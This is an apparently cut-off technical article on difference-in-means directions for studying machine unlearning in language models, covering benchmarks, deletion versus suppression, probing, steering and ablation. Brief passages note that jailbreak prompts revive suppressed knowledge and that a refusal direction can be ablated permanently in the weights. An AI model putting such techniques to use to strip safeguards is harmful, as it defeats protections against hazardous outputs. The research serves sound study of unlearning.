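# Difference-in-means directions in unlearned language models, and why a direction that separates need not be the mechanism

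## What unlearning changes and what a direction is

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses some chosen knowledge or behaviour and keeps the rest. Developers want to use it to remove private data that someone has asked them to erase, copyrighted text, and knowledge that could help a person build a weapon. It is hard to judge from a model's answers whether a method has worked, so researchers also look at the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. One of their simplest tools is the difference-in-means direction, the vector they get by averaging those numbers over one group of cases and subtracting the average over another. The groups may be two models reading the same prompts, or two kinds of prompt in one model. Such a vector often separates the groups very well. Sometimes it is also roughly what unlearning changed, but good separation is not enough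 to establish that.

### The aim, the methods and the benchmarks

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the usual aim of unlearning. It divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. The ideal result is a model that behaves like one trained on the retain set alone. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2026) calls training that model from scratch exact unlearning. This takes far too much compute for a large model, so nearly all practical methods fine-tune the existing model to try to approximate that result.

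The ideal is easy to check only in artificial cases. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. They fine-tuned models on all 200, then set the task of forgetting 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the invented authors appear nowhere else, a model never trained on the forgotten ones can serve as an exact comparison. Nobody can specify "knowledge useful for bioweapons" that precisely. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term, argues for reserving "unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified forget set. Most work on unlearning directions follows the broader common usage.

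A handful of methods recur. Gradient ascent (GA) runs training backwards on the forget set, raising the prediction loss there; the loss has no upper limit, and without an early stop the model ends up producing gibberish. Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set to hold the rest of the model in place. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also pushes down the probability of the forget-set answers, but measures it against the model before unlearning, through the loss

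$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\log\!\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ the original and $\beta$ a positive constant. Once an answer has become much less likely than it was, the push on it fades, which is why NPO damages a model more slowly than GA. Training towards "I don't know" (IDK) replaces the forget-set answers with an abstention and trains on those as ordinary targets. Representation misdirection (RMU) works on the inside of the model: it fine-tunes a few layers so that their activations on forget-set text move towards a random vector.

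*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the standard test for hazardous knowledge, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The published test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks these down into about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. WMDP is usually paired with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general academic knowledge, on which accuracy should not change. On Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, RMU reduced accuracy from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions, while MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.1%. RMU did not train on the questions themselves; for biology, its forget set was a collection of research papers on the same topics.

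### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it holds a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and this vector is the activation. The activation passes through a stack of layers (12 in GPT-2 Small, an early and very small model). Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back:

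$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + (\text{what layer } \ell \text{ computes from } h_\ell).$$

This running sum is the residual stream. Prenkaj and colleagues describe it as the channel that carries information between layers and the place where researchers usually intervene. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it. A model can therefore carry a fact through most of its layers and still not output it.

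Something similar may happen in the weights. The MLP, a part of each layer, adds together vectors stored in the weights, and the prompt determines how strongly each one counts. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for stored vectors tied to a single concept, such as Harry Potter. Across two 7-billion-parameter models, they kept 285 vectors that passed a causal check, in which adding noise to a vector spoiled answers about its concept and left answers about other concepts mostly unaffected. The unlearning methods they tried, including GA and preference-based training, barely altered these vectors. The methods instead reduced how strongly the model used them, and jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) increased their use again. The study deliberately chose concepts with an identifiable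 vector of their own, so it provides little evidence about knowledge spread across many vectors.

### Deletion and suppression

Unlearning can delete information from the model, or suppress it so that it remains in the model but no longer reaches the output. Low accuracy on the forget set is equally consistent with both. Maini and colleagues raise this problem for a model that always abstains when asked about a given person, and Li and colleagues concede that question accuracy cannot show whether knowledge is fully gone. The designer's intention doesn't settle the question either. *SoK* (2025), a survey, separates methods intended to remove information from those intended to suppress it and classifies GA as a removal method, yet GA is one of the methods that left the vectors examined by Hong and colleagues almost unchanged.

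*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) shows how little accuracy reveals about what a model contains, using models whose contents are known by construction. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base the birth cities of 108 invented people, 48 of whom were to be forgotten later. Kaleem also trained a never-taught model on the same data without those 48, and made a suppressed model by running NPO on the model that knew the cities. The lower layers were frozen during NPO, so the residual stream up to that depth stayed bit-for-bit identical. The never-taught and suppressed models had similarly low accuracy on questions about the 48 people. Comparing them by their answers gave an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.58. (AUROC is the chance that a random score from one model exceeds a random score from the other, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means no difference.) Linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read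 the city from the activations, separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 in the last layer.

Looking inside the model therefore helps, but the result depends on the test. Kaleem also tried ordinary NPO on both models and RMU on Qwen3. The probes scored 0.50 to 0.62 against the never-taught model, which looks like deletion or something close to it. Yet after fine-tuning on half of the forgotten people, the same models regained the other half faster than the never-taught model learned them, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.82. The lower AUROCs are modest, and Kaleem ran the relearning test on only one never-taught model, so nobody knows how much of the gap is noise.

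*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) takes fast relearning as a sign of suppression. Kaleem allows that the weights may instead still be close to the solution that encoded the facts, even where the residual stream carries no linear trace of them. This is partly a disagreement about what should count as "still there".

The probability of the correct answer is more informative than accuracy. The never-taught GPT-2 gives the true city an average log-probability of −9.0 (natural logarithm), while the two NPO models give it −33 and −36. Unlearning pushes the true city down relative to the other eleven candidates, which nothing in the never-taught model's training did. Some of the drop is general damage, since probabilities also fell for the cities of people no model ever learned about. Every unlearned model shows the drop, whether or not it still contains the fact, so the drop can be evidence that unlearning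 took place but not that the fact is gone.

Another approach, used in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026), is to intervene by copying activations from the unlearned model into the original model at the positions where the answer is about to appear. If the original can still produce the answer, the copied activations carried the knowledge. A score based on this test separated 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it, with an AUROC of 0.971. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the activations are, had an AUROC of 0.648.

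The mean difference in activations between a base model and its unlearned version mainly shows how far, and in which direction, activations moved. That movement is a poor guide to what the model lost. Kaleem tested a rule that classifies a change as specific to the forgotten facts if activations move at least 1.5 times as far on forget-set prompts as on control prompts. On GPT-2, an eraser that provably removes all linear information about the city did not meet this threshold. On Qwen3, the last layer of a suppressed model met it, although the 27 layers below had not changed.

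### Reading, adding and removing a direction

A direction is a vector $v$ with as many entries as the activation $h$, here always scaled to length one. A linear probe for a yes-or-no question multiplies each entry of $h$ by a weight and sums the results, so its weights also give a direction. The difference-in-means method instead subtracts one mean activation from another and needs no training.

A direction found in one model can still be informative in a fine-tuned copy. Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026), in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained uncertainty probes on models they had weakened by gradient ascent, then applied the probes to the original models. These probes gave better-calibrated confidence on hard questions than probes trained without the weakening. The researchers deliberately kept the unlearning gentle so that each weakened model stayed close to its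 original. The probes may not transfer after a harsher intervention.

Given $v$, researchers do one of these things with it:

- Read it. The projection $h\cdot v$ is a single number, the amount of $v$ that $h$ contains.
- Add it. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ while the model runs, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and may be negative.
- Remove it. Directional ablation replaces $h$ with $h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$.

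Let $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$, whose projection is 5. Ablation gives $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection is 0, and leaves the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged. The ablation formula requires $v$ to have length one, because with a longer $v$ it would subtract too much.

Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, while ablation removes whatever amount is present, which sets the component to zero. Zero may not be a normal value for that component. Suppose the projection averages 40 in the base model and 42 in the unlearned one. Ablating $v$ in the unlearned model then shifts activations by about 42, although a shift of 2 would undo the average effect of unlearning. Broken behaviour after ablation is then very weak evidence about unlearning.

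Each operation supports a different claim: that the direction separates two groups, that adding it changes the output, or that the behaviour depends on it. None of these claims implies another, though they are easy to confuse.

Reading can show, at most, that the groups differ along $v$ and that the difference holds on new data. It can't show whether any later layer responds to the component along $v$. The difference may be a side effect of unlearning that contributes nothing to the wrong answers.

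Steering tests whether later layers respond to a direction. If adding $\alpha v$ to the base model's activations makes it fail on hazardous questions, then a change of that size along $v$ is enough to cause the failure. The unlearned model may still fail for a different reason, because different changes to the activations can produce the same output. Almost any vector will also damage the model if $\alpha$ is large enough, so a more informative test compares $v$ with a random direction at the same strength and checks that MMLU accuracy doesn't drop.

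Ablation comes closest to testing whether the unlearned model needs $v$ to give wrong answers. If removing $v$ brings the correct answers back, the wrong answers depended on that component, on those prompts and at the layers where the researcher removed it. The model must also have retained the knowledge behind the answers that return, because subtracting one fixed direction supplies no facts about virology. A null result is much weaker evidence, because the knowledge may be gone, the suppression may run along several directions, or a later layer may restore the component.

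A direction that passes all of these tests is still only part of a mechanism, which is the computation that produces the behaviour. A full account would also include what in the prompt causes the model to produce that component, and how later layers use it.

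## How an unlearning direction is computed

Computing a difference-in-means direction takes a few lines of code. Most of the judgement goes into deciding what to average. The steps, in order, are:

1. Choose two groups of cases, A and B, and hold some prompts back.
2. Run the model on the remaining prompts and record the activation at one layer and one token position.
3. Average the activations in each group to get $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$.
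4. Subtract: $d = \mu_A - \mu_B$.
5. Scale to length one: $v = d / \lVert d\rVert$.
6. Check that the projections $h\cdot v$ still differ between the groups on the held-out prompts.

In a two-dimensional example with three forget-set prompts, the base model's activations are $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0,2)$, with mean $(1,1)$. The unlearned model's activations are $(7,0)$, $(8,1)$ and $(6,2)$, with mean $(7,1)$. The difference in means is $(6,0)$, and scaling it to unit length gives the direction $(1,0)$, so the projection is the first coordinate. The projections are 1, 2 and 0 in the base model and 7, 8 and 6 in the unlearned model, so any threshold between 2 and 6 separates the two models. Scaling discards the difference's length, 6, which is worth recording separately because it is the size of the average change.

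Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, applied these steps to a model that had not undergone unlearning. The study gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests with a mildly objectionable framing, such as writing a message with an unkind premise. The model asked a clarifying question on 42 of them and mostly answered the rest. Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream at layer 40 of 80, at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. He computed the direction from half of the prompts, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The AUROCs on the two held-out halves were 0.89 and 0.96.

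The held-out check is essential because each activation in this model has 8,192 numbers, and with so few prompts, a direction can by chance separate the prompts used to compute it.

### Where the method comes from

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the mean difference as a probe for whether a statement is true. Their mass-mean probe is $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, the mean activation on true statements minus the mean on false ones. They argued for it by describing a weakness of logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. When the statements also vary in an unrelated feature whose direction partly overlaps with the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights away from the truth direction to avoid interference from that feature. The mean difference still points along the truth direction, as long as the unrelated feature is equally common among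 true and false statements.

The tilt helps with classification, so for new data of the same kind, Marks and Tegmark multiply the difference in means by the inverse of the within-group covariance matrix. The result, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, is Fisher's 1936 linear discriminant. The best direction for classification therefore usually differs from the difference in means. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, mass-mean probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and interventions along them had more effect on the model's outputs.

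Two other papers from 2023 use differences between activations to steer language models. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* takes the difference between the activations for two prompts, for example one about love and one about hate. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* averages this difference over hundreds of prompt pairs to reduce noise. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method to unlearning. Forget-set and retain-set documents don't come in pairs, so it averages the activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other.

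### What the two groups are

With the base and unlearned models reading the same forget-set prompts, the difference shows what training changed on those prompts. Topic, wording and length are the same on both sides and don't create a difference by themselves. The result equals the average shift per prompt,

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(h_{\rm unlearned}(x_i) - h_{\rm base}(x_i)\bigr).$$

In the small example, every prompt shifts by exactly $(6,0)$. In a real model the shifts vary, and the average may describe none of them well. The subtraction assumes that each coordinate means the same thing in both models. That assumption is reasonable for a lightly fine-tuned copy, but the same coordinate may mean different things in two models trained from different random starting weights.

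This contrast picks up everything training did on the forget-set prompts, including general damage. Running both models on retain-set prompts as well shows how much of the shift is specific to the forget set. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compares the shift from unlearning in image classifiers with the shift from retraining without the forgotten data. It uses the cosine, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The cosine was typically moderate to high on forget samples and often near zero or negative on retain samples. The retain figures are harder to interpret because, if neither procedure moves those samples much, the cosine between two small shifts may be mostly noise.

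Comparing forget-set with retain-set prompts inside one model measures how the two topics' activations differ, rather than how unlearning changed them. In the small example, suppose the retain-set activations average $(1,5)$ in both models. In the base model, forget minus retain is $(1,1) - (1,5) = (0,-4)$. This difference existed before unlearning and is perpendicular to the shift that unlearning later caused. In the unlearned model, the same contrast gives $(7,1) - (1,5) = (6,-4)$, a mixture of the old topic difference and the new shift. Subtracting the base model's contrast leaves only the new shift, $(6,0)$.

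Real forget and retain sets differ in vocabulary, format and document length, so the direction between their means can easily reflect topic more than unlearning. A forget-versus-retain direction in an unlearned model is therefore not evidence about unlearning unless it is also computed in the base model for comparison. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) computes directions in both models for two prompt conditions, at every eighth layer from 8 to 64, and compares them by cosine similarity.

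A topic direction can still be useful for steering. Turani and colleagues leave the weights unchanged and push activations away from the forget topic while the model runs. For that purpose, it doesn't matter whether training changed the direction. Other contrasts use "I don't know" replies (as in *Nullify*, 2026), refusals, or copies of the same prompt with the names removed.

### Token position

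Researchers usually take activations at the last token of the prompt. In a left-to-right model, only that position has access to the whole prompt, and the model computes the first word of its answer from it. The alternative is to average activations over all tokens, which gives more weight to the text's subject and less to the upcoming answer.

Turani and colleagues compared token-averaged and last-token vectors for suppressing information about TOFU's fictional authors in Llama-3.2-1B. Averaged vectors suppressed more at low steering strength, but the answers turned into gibberish sooner as the strength rose. Last-token vectors needed stronger steering but kept the text fluent over a wider range of strengths. This steering result doesn't settle which kind of vector better describes what an unlearning method changed.

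The direction can also reflect which token the activations were recorded at. When Marks and Tegmark recorded at the last word of a statement instead of the punctuation after it, the activations sometimes varied mainly by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were true or false. Ending every prompt with the same token avoids this.

They had chosen the punctuation based on a causal test. They ran LLaMA-2-13B on a true statement about Toronto and a false one about Chicago, then copied activations from the true run into the false run, one layer and position at a time. Copying activations in three groups of positions and layers changed the model's answer. One group probably encodes the city, and another already encodes the answer. They looked for a representation of truth in the third group, which covers the end of the statement. Choosing a location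 this way is slower than taking the layer with the best separation, but it guarantees that later layers use something encoded there.

### Layer and subject

For the base-versus-unlearned contrast, the difference is exactly zero at every layer below the first one that training altered. Above that point it is usually non-zero, because the residual stream carries the change upwards. A large difference at layer 30 therefore doesn't mean that training altered layer 30. The raw lengths of these differences are also hard to compare across layers, because activations grow with depth. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work reporting that this growth is roughly exponential. Dividing each difference by the typical activation length at its layer makes the comparison fairer.

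Researchers often choose the steering layer by trying several. On the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, Turani and colleagues got the best balance of forgetting and fluency at layers 4 and 7. Layers 1 and 2 produced forgetting at low strength but lost fluency first. In the larger Llama models, they also settled on a layer about a quarter of the way up. Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 because probe accuracy had levelled off by then and half the network's layers were still left to respond to the steering. For ablation, Jalal-Kamali removed the same direction at all 80 layers, because a later layer could otherwise add the component back.

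Choosing the best of many layers and positions is a form of fitting, so it needs data that wasn't used to compute the directions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) computes candidate directions from 128 prompts per group and picks one using another 32 prompts.

Another choice is whether to pool subjects. Suppose unlearning shifts biology prompts by $(6,0)$ and cybersecurity prompts by $(0,6)$. If the two sets are pooled in equal numbers, the mean difference is $(3,3)$, and its direction is roughly $(0.71, 0.71)$. Removing that direction from the biology shift leaves $(3,-3)$, which still has 71% of the original length. If the two shifts had been equal and opposite, the pooled difference would have been zero, and a researcher might have concluded that nothing had changed.

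Turani and colleagues avoid this by clustering the forget set by topic and computing one vector per cluster. Their test of a single pooled vector doesn't isolate the benefit of clustering, because they also switched off the gate that restricts steering to related prompts. Either change could have caused the drop in the 1B model's general ability, from 0.60 to 0.00 on TOFU's utility score.

### How many prompts are enough

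In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) measured how many prompt pairs the mean difference needs to become stable. Braun computed a reference vector from 500 prompt pairs for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, then computed vectors from smaller samples, drawing 25 samples at each size. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity with the reference exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150.

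These figures flatter the method, since each sample came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. A rough correction is possible if the pairs scatter independently around a common difference. Let $s^2$ be the variance of a single pair, summed over all coordinates and divided by the squared length of that common difference. The expected cosines are then about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s^2/500}{1+s^2/n}}\ \text{ against the reference,}\qquad \frac{1}{1+s^2/n}\ \text{ between two separate samples of } n.$$

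A cosine of 0.95 at $n=150$ implies $s^2 \approx 24$, so directions computed from two separate samples of 150 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.86. That is still good agreement, but treating 0.95 as a measure of reproducibility would be too optimistic.

Reproducibility can be measured by computing a direction on each half of the data and comparing the two. Jalal-Kamali's two difference-in-means directions, from 50 prompts each, had a cosine of 0.82. Random control directions had a cosine of 0.01, about what chance gives with 8,192 coordinates. Directions trained with ridge regression separated held-out prompts equally well on average, but their cosine across the two halves was only 0.29. With so few prompts, many different directions separate the groups, and the difference in means is more repeatable than ridge regression.

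Two directions computed from separate halves of the data can have low cosine similarity and still behave alike. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) trains directions to predict which answers people prefer. Two directions trained on separate halves of the users had a cosine similarity of just 0.37, but their scores on held-out comparisons correlated at 0.92. On one half's comparisons, accuracy was 67.0% with the other half's direction and 67.2% with its own. Either direction would therefore work as a classifier, but such similar behavior makes it hard to say which direction unlearning changed.

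High agreement between halves should also be compared with the agreement between directions for different concepts. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computes emotion directions in a speech model from separate halves of ten speakers. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly above the 0.60 between angry and surprised. When both emotions used the same speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between their directions came from the shared voices. For unlearning, the two halves should likewise contain different authors or topics, or their directions will agree partly because the halves share names. Even with this split, a bias that runs through the whole forget set will show up in both halves.

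### Setting a component to zero or to its base mean

Return to the three forget-set prompts. With $v = (1,0)$, directional ablation sets every first coordinate in the unlearned model to 0. But the base values were 1, 2 and 0, so only the third prompt ends up where it started. The alternative is to reset the component to its average in the base model:

$$h' = h - \bigl(h\cdot v - \mu_{\rm base}\cdot v\bigr)\,v.$$

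| Prompt | Base | Unlearned | Component set to 0 | Component reset to base mean | Mean difference subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (7, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (8, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | (6, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |

Setting the component to 0 or resetting it to 1 replaces three different values with a constant, which erases whatever the base model encoded in the variation between prompts. Subtracting $(6,0)$ keeps that variation and here restores the base activations exactly, but only because unlearning had shifted every prompt's activation by the same amount. On a retain-set prompt whose activation hadn't shifted, the subtraction would introduce an error of 6.

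In this example zero is close to the base mean, but it need not be. If we added 40 to every first coordinate in both models, the mean difference would still be $(6,0)$, but ablation would miss the base values by 40 or more. Resetting to the base mean would still never be off by more than 1. A researcher therefore can't tell from the mean difference alone whether ablation is a small correction or a huge one.

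In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) make this argument for steering in general. They point out that typical activations are often far from the origin and that most behaviours normally occur at some nonzero level. Their formula adds back the component of a reference group's mean along the direction, as the reset above does with the base model. In a version of RWKV, a recurrent language model, ablating a direction without this correction produced strings of digits and fragments, while the corrected method produced coherent text.

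Experiments that remove whole components of a language model, such as attention heads, also suggest that zero ablation is more disruptive than other kinds of ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found it too aggressive because the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that it changed the length of the residual stream more than other ablations did. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found zero clearly less damaging than the mean in image networks, perhaps because units in such networks are often at zero already. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) starts with the mean and adjusts the replacement constant until the ablation does as little harm as possible.

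A practical advantage of zero ablation is that anyone who has the weights can make it permanent. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* proves that applying the ablation throughout the model is equivalent to replacing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - vv^{\top}W$.

Unlearning researchers normally have the base model, so they can compute its mean component along the direction. Resetting the component to that mean is a safer default than setting it to zero. Running both versions helps to interpret a failure, because if the model breaks only when the component is set to zero, the choice of constant probably caused the damage. Both versions need a control that applies the same operation to a random direction. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which studies a network that generates simulated particle collisions, resets a component to its average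 and repeats the reset along random directions. The random resets broadened the peak under study by 1–4%, which indicates how much disturbance to expect from the operation itself.

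## Why a direction can separate two groups without producing the behaviour

A difference-in-means direction can separate held-out prompts almost perfectly even if no later layer uses it. It can also miss most of the change that unlearning made to the model's activations on any single prompt. Both failures and the best argument for using the method anyway follow from fairly simple linear algebra.

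### The mean difference and the best classifier

Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean activations of the two groups and $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$ their difference before scaling. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix within the groups, which describes how widely activations scatter in each direction. The linear discriminant $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which Marks and Tegmark used for classification, is the direction $w$ that maximises

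$$\frac{(w\cdot\delta)^2}{w^{\top}\Sigma\,w},$$

the squared gap between the group means relative to the scatter within the groups. If both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC.

Braun notes that the two directions coincide when activations scatter equally in every direction. More generally, they coincide whenever $\delta$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, meaning that multiplying $\delta$ by $\Sigma$ only rescales it. Otherwise, cancelling noise makes the discriminant point in a different direction from $\delta$, sometimes a very different one.

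Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain imaging, where the coordinates are measurement channels. Their group means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so $\delta = (3, 0)$ and the second channel has the same mean in both groups. With the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30\\ -0.30 & 0.15\end{pmatrix},$$

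the discriminant is proportional to $(1, 2)$. The best classifier therefore gives twice as much weight to the channel that on its own contains no information about the group. It does so because the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. When noise raises the first channel it tends to lower the second, so much of it cancels in the sum $x_1 + 2x_2$. The variance within each group falls from 1.02 to 0.42 while the gap between the means stays at 3, which raises the AUROC from about 0.98 to more than 0.999.

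Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and contrast them with a pattern, which shows where a signal appears in the data. Multiplying a filter by the covariance of the data gives its pattern. In the example, $\Sigma\,(1,2)^{\top} = (0.42, 0)^{\top}$, which points along $\delta$. (Using the covariance of both groups combined changes the length but not the direction.) Sadeghi and Becker (2026) show in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that the pattern of the linear discriminant is always the mean difference. The filter and the pattern serve different purposes, so it makes little sense to ask which better estimates "the" direction.

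Haufe and colleagues also found that filters varied more than patterns across 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, because a filter depends on the noise as well as the signal. This may partly explain why Jalal-Kamali's mean differences agreed much better across halves of the data than the ridge-regression directions did.

A large classifier weight is therefore poor evidence that unlearning changed a coordinate. The mean difference avoids that mistake, but it includes every coordinate whose average differs between the groups, whatever the reason. Haufe and colleagues concede that patterns can't separate processes that occur together. In language models, later layers also multiply the activation by their own weights, so the model itself applies a filter, and we can't identify that filter from $\delta$.

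### The worst-case argument for the mean difference

Researchers don't know the model's filter, which is also the best reason to edit along $\delta$. Nora Belrose makes this argument on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group. Suppose the model measures a concept with an unknown linear score $\beta\cdot h + \alpha$. Belrose assumes only that this score predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss such as cross-entropy. The labels may be noisy, and the model's concept may differ somewhat from the researcher's.

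The argument has three steps:

1. The product $\beta\cdot\delta$ must be positive. It equals the average score in group 1 minus the average score in group 0. By Jensen's inequality, replacing every score with its group's average can't increase a convex loss. If $\beta\cdot\delta$ were zero or negative, those averages would be equal or in the wrong order, and a constant guess would do at least as well.
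2. Nothing else about the direction of $\beta$ follows from the assumption. Any $\beta$ with $\beta\cdot\delta > 0$ can beat a constant guess after suitable rescaling and a suitable choice of $\alpha$.
3. Adding a unit vector $u$ to the activation changes the score by $\beta\cdot u$. If $u$ has any part perpendicular to $\delta$, some permitted $\beta$ points so strongly against that part that the edit lowers the score. Only $u = \delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$ raises the score for every permitted $\beta$.

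This guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, which can be arbitrarily small because $\beta\cdot\delta$ only has to be positive. The argument also assumes that the model reads the concept linearly and that what it reads is related to the labels. If $\beta$ is perpendicular to $\delta$, steering along $\delta$ has no effect on the score.

A direction that is best in the worst case can still be worse than another direction in a particular case. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They replaced $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ with $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\delta$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ keeps the adjustment for covariance, and a very large one gives the direction of $\delta$. They chose steering strengths so that every direction changed the model's predictions on neutral text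 by the same amount.

The best steering direction was closer to $\delta$ than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, though, an intermediate direction steered 27–56% more strongly than $\delta$. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and steering texts matched, so it is a weak reason to abandon the mean difference. There is much stronger evidence that the best probe and the best steering direction differ.

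### Separation by chance

With few prompts and many coordinates, a linear score can separate groups that don't differ at all. Take $n$ prompts whose activations $h_i$ have $d$ coordinates, and give each prompt an arbitrary label $y_i$. A score that reproduces every label has to satisfy

$$w\cdot h_i = y_i \quad\text{for } i = 1,\dots,n,$$

which is $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns. If $n\le d$ and no activation is a weighted sum of the others, a solution exists for any labels whatsoever. A linear probe can thus perfectly separate 100 prompts labelled by coin toss when each activation has 8,192 numbers.

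The mean difference has no weights to fit, but it suffers from a version of the same problem. Every prompt contributes to its own group's mean, which pulls $\delta$ slightly towards it. As an illustration, let the activations be pure noise with equal variance in all 8,192 coordinates, and put 50 prompts in each group. On those prompts, the average projections of the two groups will differ by about

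$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 8192}{50}} \approx 18$$

standard deviations. On new prompts they will differ, on average, by nothing. Real activations vary mostly in a smaller number of directions, which weakens the effect. Still, if the noise were spread evenly over just 100 directions, the gap would be about 2 standard deviations, and the AUROC on the prompts used for fitting would be about 0.92.

The discriminant also has a problem with small samples. Sadeghi and Becker add $\lambda I$ because the estimated $\Sigma$ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, their formula gives the part of $\delta$ that is perpendicular to all the scatter observed within the groups. Every fitted prompt in a group has exactly the same projection along that direction, so the groups look perfectly separated, as they would even if the labels were random.

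Testing the direction on held-out prompts reveals this kind of chance separation, but it doesn't reveal when a real difference between the groups is irrelevant to the behaviour, because held-out prompts from the same source have that difference too.

### What removing the mean difference guarantees

Directional ablation along $v = \delta/\lVert\delta\rVert$ makes the group means equal, because the difference between them becomes

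$$\delta - (\delta\cdot v)\,v = \delta - \delta = 0.$$

*LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing a chosen concept from a model's activations, proves that if the group means are equal, no linear predictor of the group can achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess. The proof again uses Jensen's inequality to show that a linear predictor's loss is at least what it would be if every activation sat at its group's mean. With equal means, the groups would then be indistinguishable. Conversely, if no linear predictor beats a constant guess under cross-entropy, the means must be equal.

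Removing a probe's direction usually doesn't achieve this. In the example of Haufe and colleagues, ablating the best classifier's direction, $(1,2)$ scaled to unit length, leaves a difference between the means of

$$(3,0) - (0.6,1.2) = (2.4,-1.2).$$

What remains after removing the direction still has 89% of the original length, and a newly fitted probe would separate the groups with an AUROC of about 0.97. In state-tracking tasks, a refitted probe can also recover the information after researchers remove the first probe's direction.

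Repeating the procedure helps only slowly. Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP) repeatedly fits a linear classifier and removes its directions. *LEACE* applied it to parts of speech in BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common class. Removing only 17 dimensions was enough to equalise the means of the 18 part-of-speech classes.

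Ablating $\delta$ is also a larger edit than necessary. For two groups, the method proposed in *LEACE* comes down to

$$h' = h - \bigl(w\cdot(h-\mu)\bigr)\,\delta,$$

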